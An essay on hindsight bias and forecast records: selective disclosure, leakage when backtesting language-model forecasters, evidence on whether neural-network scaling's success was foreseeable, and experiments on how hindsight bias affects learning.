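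Someone who makes ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, but if she makes a separate record for every possible set of answers, one is certain to be perfect. Readers therefore need to know all the predictions a forecaster made, not just the date of the ones she shows them. She can help by publishing a single digest of a numbered list of all her predictions and promising to reveal the whole list on a fixed day. Readers still have to trust that she hasn't published other lists elsewhere.

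Selective disclosure can create a false impression of skill even when nobody is cheating. If 1,024 people each toss coins to predict ten yes-or-no events, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets everything right. A journalist who interviews only that person will give readers this false impression. Anyone searching for early predictions about neural network scaling has a similar problem, because people are more likely to keep quoting the successful ones.

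### Platforms, bets, panels and research archives

Public archives make selective disclosure harder, but each kind leaves something out.

| Type of record | Who chooses the questions | What readers can usually check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting platform | Staff and users | Forecasts and their dates | Why a user skipped some questions; second accounts |
| Public bet | The two bettors | Terms, odds and date | Exact probabilities; other bets |
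| Expert panel | The organisers | Group averages on a known date | Individual answers; experts who declined |
| Research-prediction archive | Researchers running the studies | Forecasts made before the results | Results of unfinished or unpublished studies |

Prediction platforms can preserve opinions that people would later find hard to reconstruct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a question on Manifold about whether AI would earn at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. But users choose which questions to answer, so a user's good score may partly reflect easy questions.

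A bet gives both sides a reason to settle the terms in advance, but it reveals less about how likely each side thinks the outcome is. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even if her chance of winning is 25%, so she probably thinks it is higher, but she could think it is 30% or 90%. One bet is also weak evidence about a general theory. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over the next ten years, after allowing for inflation. Simon won, but later analyses found that Ehrlich would have won in most other ten-year periods since 1900.

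Everyone on an expert panel is asked the same questions, so members can't answer only the ones they like. But the panel may be small. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in which each question has eight answers on average and sometimes only three.

Research-prediction archives address hindsight bias most directly. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed some findings about American soldiers that seemed obvious, then revealed that the research had found the opposite. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* presents collecting forecasts before a study begins as a systematic answer to this problem.

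DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, point out that researchers have no systematic record of what their field expected before a study. With such a record, they could compare a result with the average expert prediction instead of only with "no effect". A treatment that does nothing is interesting if experts expected it to work, so journals might be more willing to publish the result. Past forecasts could also help researchers choose experiments. In their example, a team has a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but only enough participants to test three.

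The Social Science Prediction Platform, which grew out of this proposal, listed 150 studies and 76,313 predictions in June 2026. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, so they couldn't select only the successes. The average forecast predicted the real effect quite well but tended to be too high, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for only 66 of the projects. If researchers are slower to report disappointing results, the forecasts for the other 34 might prove even more overoptimistic.

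DellaVigna and Vivalt also asked people to predict the findings of this analysis. The entry for *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* has a version number and a closing date of 8 August 2025. This record is stronger than the usual preregistration, which contains only the researchers' own hypotheses and plans, because it also shows what other people expected.

### Testing language models on past questions

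A new AI model has no record of forecasts about last year's events, because it did not exist then. To estimate how well it would have forecast them, researchers can run a backtest, which means asking the model about those events as if it were still an earlier date. But the text the model was trained on, gathered up to a training cutoff, may describe what happened. If the model can search the web, it may also find the answer there.

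Telling a model to ignore the outcome isn't reliable, just as it wasn't with Fischhoff's readers. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which neither this instruction nor stating a past date reliably restored what a model would have known at the time. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge predate the chosen day.

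The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 includes this question because its answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

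Searching only for old pages doesn't reliably keep out later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues used Google's date filter to look for information on 393 past questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the chosen date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One search about North Korean missiles returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.

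A model that had not learned the outcomes in training had a Brier score of 0.242 when given clean documents and 0.108 when given documents containing strong clues. These figures come from 93 questions for which the search had found a page revealing the answer, so they show how much a leak can help, not how much leaks distort a backtest on average.

### How much leakage remains

Alur and colleagues tried to measure leakage in their own system, AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater developed. They estimate that about 1.65% of its search results contained later knowledge. They used a second model to flag suspicious results and checked 502 cases by hand. Of the 81 flagged cases, 16 had leaked, as had nine of the 421 unflagged cases.

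That is 20% of the flagged cases and 2.1% of the rest. At those rates, any mixture of the two groups would leak at least 2.1% of the time, so the estimate of 1.65% looks a little low, although nine cases are too few to rule it out. The estimate also isn't comparable with El Lahib and colleagues' 71%, which is a share of questions rather than search results. If a system read 40 results for a question, and each independently had a 1.65% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 49%.

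The leaks seem to have had little effect on the scores. Leaving out everything the second model flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on questions with at least five flags gave 0.1166. Neither check accounts for leaks that the second model missed.

Alur and colleagues also tested AIA Forecaster on questions that were still open, so it couldn't have had access to the answers. On the 64 questions that soon closed, it scored 0.1002 and prediction-market prices scored 0.1111, but the sample was too small to show which was better.

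### Freezing the past

Several recent systems try to recreate the information available on an earlier date. One of them, OracleProto, uses a question only if its simulated date is on or after the model's training cutoff. The test software sets the date limit on searches, so the model can't change it. A second model then removes results that contain later information, without seeing the question or its answer. Ma and colleagues found leaks in 1.37% of the remaining results. Each question's simulated date is the day before the answer becomes known, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a year ahead.

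*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the changing web with a fixed archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each question, the model can read only what people posted before the chosen date. Eight of the nine models tested forecast better with the archive than without it.

Their choice of questions may exaggerate this benefit. They began with 3,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and kept 216 from those for which the archive contained strong evidence. They measured that evidence by how well earlier posts supported the outcome that actually occurred, so the selection favored questions where the posts pointed to the right answer. They also balanced the "yes" and "no" answers, although 83% of the original questions had resolved "no".

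*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stored collection of 14,141 articles and hides any dated after the simulated forecast. It also excludes questions that began before the model's training cutoff. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the full set correctly, but 52.7% of the questions that remained after this exclusion.

Remembered answers may not explain the whole drop, because models may also know more about the background to older questions. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, though they couldn't have memorised any of the answers. A model's knowledge gets staler as events move further past its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, so testers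 also need a comparison, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

A partial leak of the outcome can remove most of a forecast's penalty. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. A hint that moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09.

Freezing the documents may not keep later information out of a system that also learns from use. Zhou and colleagues tested this with document searches, not forecasts. When they kept the documents the same but let the system draw on records of later searches, the share of relevant documents it found rose by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

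### Problems that a date doesn't solve

A forecast recorded before the event avoids these leaks, but it may still answer a badly chosen question. Researchers who write questions afterwards from news reports can include ones that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Questions written in advance can also be unrepresentative, because users of forecasting platforms tend to prefer topics that are fun to forecast.

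Written criteria don't prevent every dispute. In 2025 Polymarket users argued over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. Several news outlets had called his outfit a suit, but the market settled on "no". A record should therefore name who will decide unclear cases, and reviewers should check whether a forecaster's score depends on a few disputed rulings.

A long record may also contain few independent events. One of Alur and colleagues' tests has 1,610 questions, but they come from only 322 markets, each used on five dates. If a market ends in a surprise, all five forecasts about it will tend to look bad.

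Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit connections between questions. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster gives 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler picks a winner and gives 95% to every outcome that would follow from that side's victory. She scores 0.0025 and ranks first if she picked correctly, and scores 0.9025 if she didn't. Her expected score is much worse than the honest forecaster's, but after one election she has an even chance of looking brilliant for 20 correct forecasts that all depended on one lucky guess.

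Finally, a record is useful only if someone makes it and later checks it. Commenting on DellaVigna and colleagues' proposal, Rick Davies, who writes about evaluation, said he had argued for years that evaluators should first ask clients what they expect to find. He couldn't think of a case where he had succeeded. Hindsight bias also discourages checking, because people who are sure they remember their forecasts have little reason to look them up.

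## Was the success of neural network scaling obvious?

By 2026 some people who had bet on scaling (improving neural networks by increasing model size, data and computing power) said its success was roughly what they had expected. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), the head of Anthropic said that AI had advanced about as fast as he thought it would, give or take a year or two. A year earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that the laws of scaling were accurate over many orders of magnitude. In spring 2026, Kim wrote in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's heavy spending on computing capacity was "looking prescient".

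Other people, looking back, see limits to scaling. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of AlexNet's creators, said that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM told the psychologist Gary Marcus that several people now saw diminishing returns from large language models. Marcus replied that he had written an essay in 2022 on why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person.

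### Four claims under one name

Both groups could be right, because "scaling works" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What would count against it | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls predictably with scale | The error stops falling, or falls erratically | Settled for the range that researchers have published |
| Useful abilities follow | Error falls, but models get no better at tasks people care about | Settled in general, but people dispute how much scale contributed |
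| Firms will pay for those abilities | Models improve, but few customers buy them | Settled for revenue, disputed for profit |
| Scaling is enough for human-level intelligence | Much larger models still lack some important human ability | Disputed |

The first claim has the oldest and strongest evidence. Someone who expected in 2019 that error would keep falling may deserve credit for that, but not for predicting chatbots, Anthropic's revenue or human-level AI.

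### How predictably error falls

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested neural networks on translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in training data cut the error by about the same percentage. No existing theory explained how steep the curves were.

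These researchers, who worked at the Chinese company Baidu, also wrote that people already widely believed that larger models and training sets would improve accuracy and lead to better products. This was therefore an ordinary opinion in 2017, and the new part was how regular the improvement was. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) similarly says that researchers had long known that more data helps, but had no formula to predict how much a larger model would reduce error.

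In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI published such a formula for language models. These models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When data and training time were not the limiting factors, Kaplan's team found that

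*L* = (*N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant of about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.30. GPT-3 had 175 billion, which gives 1.60. Making the model 117 times larger should therefore cut the loss by about 30%. A model that gave every correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30, and one that gave every correct token a 20% chance would have a loss of 1.60.

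Kaplan's team had fitted the formula to models no larger than GPT-2, so using it for GPT-3 meant extrapolating far beyond the data. GPT-3 surprised even the essayist Gwern Branwen, one of the best-known early advocates of scaling, as he admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He had read the scaling papers, but results from other companies' large models had made him suspect that the gains were shrinking. He had thought that further growth might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss was still falling roughly as forecast.

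In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that Kaplan's team had recommended putting too much extra computing power into larger models and too little into more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about the same computing power. The correction left the general pattern intact, but outsiders can't easily check whether it still holds for the newest models, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts among the least transparent.

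### Why lower error didn't reveal what models could do

The loss is an average over every kind of text, so it reveals little about any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can't add assigns the right answer a probability of 1%, and a later model that can add assigns it 99%. Learning to add has reduced the average loss by only about 0.0005, less than a thousandth of the predicted fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Someone looking only at the loss couldn't tell whether the model had learned arithmetic.

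Another problem is that, on tasks with many steps, a steady improvement in accuracy on each step can look like a sudden leap in the test score. If a calculation has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get the whole calculation right about 12% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 98%, it will succeed about 67% of the time.

The kind of training text matters too. Amodei recalls that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and that getting better at predicting such text didn't help much with other tasks. Models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. He remembers being struck that GPT-2 could take a list of house sizes and prices and continue the pattern, though not very well.

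People at the time knew about this gap between loss and ability. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the test results of eight models of different sizes to project how larger ones would do, and said that these projections did not follow directly from the scaling laws. Branwen thought that GPT-3's scores on standard language tests did not indicate how inventive its writing would be. He also asked how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge, and when.

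A sceptic could therefore accept that error would keep falling and still expect little from it. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, written after GPT-3, predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it. This prediction looks wrong now. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But that system isn't just a larger GPT-3, so the author could say the prediction was about a different kind of system.

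Companies' actions are also evidence of what they expected. Branwen cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, which Google could easily have afforded. If Google's managers had been sure that a model of that size would be so useful, they would have had good reason to build one first. They may have expected the error to fall without expecting the result to be worth $5 million.

### A forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU

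In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from high-school to postgraduate level.

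When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had considered likely. They also slightly underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos, but overestimated how well systems would cope with images altered to fool them.

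The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, gives the previous best score as about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic, so that single figure is a poor measure of the forecasters' skill. Their more serious mistake was to give almost no chance to a large jump in the score.

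Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may excuse some of their error. Steinhardt also paid a group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast without those limits, but the group gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. One commenter on Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Anyone could have found this in 2021, and it was a good reason to allow for a leap, but the commenter admitted thinking of it only afterwards.

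Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected MATH scores above 50% by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. He acknowledged that he had no recorded predictions from typical researchers to confirm his belief.

The next year's results made Steinhardt less sure. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. AI experts in a separate tournament also seemed to be doing better than generalist forecasters. Steinhardt suggested that his earlier impression of experts came from casual conversations, and that they do better when they have to give numbers. His improvement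 is slight evidence against the charge in Branwen's essay that AI researchers learn nothing from failed predictions.

The experts in that tournament still expected too little progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave probabilities of 21.4% and 25% to the results that followed on MATH and MMLU, while superforecasters gave 9.3% and 7.2%. An outcome with a 20% chance isn't shocking, and the two results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised both scores.

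Neither benchmark is much use for comparing the best models any more. By 2025 leading models answered well over 90% of MATH questions correctly, and Stanford HAI lists MMLU among the tests on which they match or exceed people. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Readers who first encounter MATH as a test that every good model passes may find it hard to believe that 12.7% was once a serious forecast.

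### What the early believers wrote down

Amodei's claim to have believed in scaling early rests largely on a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He says it listed about seven things that matter much more than clever new methods, including computing power, the amount and quality of data, training time and a goal that still works at large scale. He dates the memo to 2017 but also says GPT-1 had just come out when it was written, and GPT-1 came out in June 2018. He may have been thinking of the work on GPT-1, which he also places in 2017.

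The memo doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check its date or wording. Amodei now says that its list covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Reinforcement learning has been a major source of recent progress, so the memo was a weaker forecast if he has unknowingly added it to his account since. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* concludes that he probably isn't rewriting history, though it argues that he had earlier expected too much, too soon from AI in coding.

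In May 2018, OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which Amodei co-authored. It showed that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months. This proves he was paying attention to computing power by then, but not that he expected it to produce general intelligence.

Amodei says that when he first saw scaling work in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would lead where he hoped, much higher than other people thought. This figure comes from memory, and hindsight bias would tend to raise it. If one of the most committed believers in scaling gave it even odds, its success wasn't obvious.

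Richard Sutton published his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019. He argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The essay supports a broad version of the second claim, but Sutton gave no dates or quantities in it and didn't predict the success of language models. He doesn't regard that success as proof of his point. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, describes him as unconvinced by large language models. Patel paraphrases him as saying that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet.

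Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis*, is more specific. A bibliography dates the essay 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, but the current version describes the reaction after OpenAI later let people try the model, and it cites work from 2021. Crediting Branwen with a particular prediction therefore requires finding it in an archived copy from the time.

He got some important things right, including that companies would train models at least 100 times the scale of GPT-3. But he also thought scaling was so unpopular an idea that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". What followed could fairly be called an arms race, and his admirers seldom quote his prediction about GPT-3's influence.

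In May 2022, Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper had met with "much scoffing" and that the consensus was disappointment. His 2020 essay does describe a lack of interest. But in December 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the GPT-3 paper one of its best-paper awards. Branwen may have exaggerated how isolated believers in scaling were, since people who turned out to be right have a reason to remember more opposition than they faced.

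### What other researchers believed in 2022

A survey is better evidence about the field than anyone's memory of it. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Their results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. Respondents said whether they agreed with various statements and estimated what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

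| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can practically solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 12 to 19 points lower |

The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Someone who says in 2026 that "everyone believed in scaling by 2022" may be accurately remembering how the field looked to its members, even though most of them didn't believe in scaling themselves.

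The first statement is also very strong, because it covers *any* important problem and allows for all the computing power and data that could exist this century. A researcher could reject it and still expect larger models to be extremely useful. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. The 83% who rejected the first statement therefore didn't all doubt scaling in general, and later progress hasn't proved them wrong.

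The sample may not represent the field well. The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, 73% worked in universities, and 58% were American. Researchers in companies, who had better access to large models, may have been keener on scaling. But the first statement would have had majority support only if the people who didn't answer held very different views from those who did.

### Whether customers would pay

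Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This revenue shows that people will pay for language models, but Amodei was worried about whether the payments would cover the cost of building them. Fortune (2026) reported in February his view that even slightly misjudging how much to spend could ruin the company. He had little doubt that the technology would improve, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* explains that he was far from sure how quickly better models would bring in money.

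Only about two months later, Kim called OpenAI's larger bet prescient, because demand had surged and Anthropic risked running out of capacity. This shows how outcome bias can arise. If demand had been disappointing that spring, the same spending would have looked reckless and Amodei's restraint wise. Judging the two decisions requires knowing how much demand each company expected and how badly a wrong guess would have hurt it. Investors now have more information, because Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares was public by late October 2026, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei*.

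### The sceptics' record

Critics of scaling have also claimed foresight. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022) opens with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2022, so the remark was a good example of overconfidence in deep learning.

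Less than four months after Marcus's essay appeared, Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%. Marcus can reasonably answer that the essay was about AGI, since it also questioned whether the measures that improved with scale captured real understanding. But a reader in March 2022 could easily have taken "hitting a wall" in the title to mean that progress was about to slow down. His later summary keeps the claim about AGI, which nobody has yet disproved, but omits the suggestion of an imminent slowdown, which events contradicted.

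Marcus had used the image of a wall before, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, where he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and said that he had anticipated this in 2012. MIT Technology Review covered the paper in January 2018 in *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype*. His warning had no deadline, so nothing could prove it wrong. The paper also contains evidence that the success of scaling wasn't obvious. Marcus noted that Hinton himself had begun to hint at deep learning's limits in 2017, the year Hestness and colleagues published their scaling curves.

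In November 2024 The Information and Reuters reported that OpenAI and other companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. These reports may well have been accurate about pretraining at the time, but people who concluded that AI as a whole was slowing down were wrong. OpenAI had already released o1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it announced the stronger o3 in December.

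Yann LeCun has been more precise about what he thinks language models can't do. In January 2022 he said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer that question. They may have learned the answer from people discussing his example, but he had said that text would never be enough. More broadly, he thinks human-level intelligence requires systems that learn how the world works from more than text. He proposed a design for such systems in 2022, left Meta at the end of 2025 to build them, and still held this view in 2026. His view concerns only the fourth claim, so AI companies' revenue and their models' scores on mathematics tests can't refute it.

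### How much came from other methods

Even the early gains on MATH weren't due to model size alone. Google had given Minerva extra training on mathematical text. When Steinhardt analysed the rise to 69.6% in 2023, he attributed about 8 points to training on solutions written out step by step. He had expected a larger, better-trained model to add about 6 points by itself. But he thought most of the improvement on MMLU came from scaling up.

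Later gains came more from reinforcement learning and from letting models spend longer on each answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% before o3 to 24% after it. A larger pretrained model wasn't the main reason for that jump.

Whether this counts as a success for scaling depends on what "scaling" means. Amodei thinks it does count, because models improve steadily as companies put more computing power into reinforcement learning, just as they did with pretraining. He adds that pretraining is still producing gains. Patel objects that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the one for pretraining. Almost any progress will confirm scaling if the word means using more computing power in any way that works, but if it means making GPT-3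 larger and changing nothing else, scaling stopped being a full explanation years ago. Judging a forecast fairly requires using the meaning the forecaster had in mind at the time, which few forecasters spelled out.

The same ambiguity affects the fourth claim. Amodei admits it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people learn from far fewer, but he guesses it won't matter. He gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Apart from events such as a war over Taiwan, his main doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

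## How hindsight bias blunts learning from surprises

People who didn't expect scaling to work can learn from its success only if they remember not expecting it. Fischhoff and Beyth made this argument about forecasts in general. In their example, someone gives an event a 30% chance and is unprepared when it happens. Later she remembers giving it 50%. She concludes that she more or less knew it was coming and only failed to get ready. She resolves to prepare in future for anything she gives a 50% chance, so the next event she gives 30% catches her unprepared too.

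If she had remembered her real forecast, she might have realised how much her information left uncertain and seen that her rule for taking precautions was wrong. If a precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 20%. Her forecast of 30% may have been sound, and her mistake was not taking the precaution.

Forgetting that an outcome was surprising can also hide a faulty model. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 30% chance each, and six of them happen. If 30% was the right figure, six or more would happen only about 5% of the time, so she has good reason to doubt her method. But if she remembers giving about 50% to the six that happened and 20% to the four that didn't, she will think that with her method she could distinguish the likelier events from the less likely ones.

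Fischhoff and Beyth admitted that this harm was speculation, because they had tested people's memories and not their later forecasts. In a footnote, they acknowledged the objection that a forecaster might need only accurate beliefs about the world now, whether or not she remembers her old ones. They replied that people's beliefs after an event are usually not accurate either.

In *Hindsight*, Collins describes the problem at clinicopathologic conferences. The doctor who presents a case often gets the diagnosis wrong. Once the pathologist announces the right answer, many people in the audience decide that the case was easy and wonder why the hospital no longer hires doctors as clever as themselves. They criticise the presenter and learn nothing about diagnosing such cases. The description is plausible, but it doesn't include data on how well the audience diagnosed later patients.

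### Evidence that the bias does harm

In *Outcome Feedback*, Hoch and Loewenstein (1989) found that people who had seen the answers to problems tended to overestimate how well others would do on them. But they were also better at telling hard problems from easy ones, because an unexpected answer is a sign that a problem is hard.

Suppose that 80% of people can answer one question, 50% a second and 20% a third. Someone who hasn't seen the answers might guess 50% for each, for an average error of 20 points. Someone who has seen them might guess 90%, 65% and 45%. All three guesses are too high, but they are in the right order and their average error is only about 17 points. So hindsight bias needn't remove all the useful information in a surprise. However, these are judgments of how difficult problems are when the answers are already known, not predictions of the next uncertain event.

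Biais and Weber (2009), in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, studied a more direct harm. Investors need to know how volatile a price is, or how widely it tends to move, and they can learn this partly from how far their own expectations were wrong. Biais and Weber's mathematical model implies that people with hindsight bias will underestimate volatility because they forget how little they knew.

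To see why, suppose that someone's memory of each forecast moves a fraction *h* of the way towards the outcome. Then

remembered error = (1 − *h*) × real error

If her real errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and *h* is 0.4, she will remember errors with a standard deviation of only 3 points. If her real errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a return at least 10 points below her forecast is about 1 in 44. From the errors she remembers, she would estimate the chance at about 1 in 2,300, so she might borrow far too much money.

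In an experiment with 66 students at Mannheim University, Biais and Weber found that hindsight bias reduced estimates of volatility. They then tested 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, and the more biased bankers performed worse. The result held after they controlled for location, information, overconfidence and experience.

The bankers provide the best evidence here that hindsight bias does harm outside the laboratory, but this evidence is only a correlation. Bankers who pay little attention to their mistakes might both misremember their forecasts and do their jobs badly. Poor performance could also cause the bias, because bankers who perform poorly have more failures to explain away.

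### Better estimates alongside the bias

In other experiments, people showed hindsight bias while their judgments improved. In *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate the populations of countries, showed them the true figures and then asked them to recall their estimates. As usual, the recalled estimates had shifted towards the truth. But participants also became better at estimating the populations of countries whose figures they hadn't seen.

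Gross and colleagues proposed that both changes have the same cause. Someone who reads that Spain has 48 million people learns Spain's population and also gets a better idea of how many people countries tend to have. If she can't remember an earlier estimate, she works it out again using this improved knowledge. RAFT explains misremembered choices similarly.

If this is right, information about other countries should also produce hindsight bias, and Gross and colleagues found that it did in their second experiment. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) repeated that experiment with a more familiar subject, the sugar content of food. The 300 people in their analysis each estimated the grams of sugar in 32 foods, such as an 85-gram kiwi. They then saw one of four kinds of information, tried to recall their estimates and finally estimated the sugar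 in 32 new foods.

The table gives the change in average error from the first estimates, as reported in Kreis's (2025) dissertation, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, which includes the study. A fall in the first column of figures shows hindsight bias, and a fall in the second shows learning. The figures leave out first estimates that were exactly right or that participants recalled exactly.

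| What participants saw | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| True values for the same foods | −2.9 g | −6.6 g |
| True values for other foods | −2.3 g | −3.7 g |
| The first group's numbers, labelled as the longitudes of cities | +0.9 g | +0.5 g |
| An unrelated text | +1.1 g | −0.9 g |

Participants in the first two groups showed both hindsight bias and learning. In the other two groups, the evidence favoured no real change of either kind. Participants who saw the longitudes had read the same numbers as the first group, so seeing a number wasn't enough to shift their memories towards it. This counts against the simplest form of anchoring, although anchoring might matter more if people had to recall each estimate immediately after seeing a number.

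Kinds of food that produced more hindsight bias also tended to produce more learning. In the group that saw the true values for the same foods, first estimates were much worse for drinks than for oils and fats. For drinks, the error fell by 9.5 grams in new estimates and by 5.1 grams in recalled estimates, compared with 4.2 and 1.9 grams for oils and fats. People apparently learned more and also misremembered more when they had more to learn.

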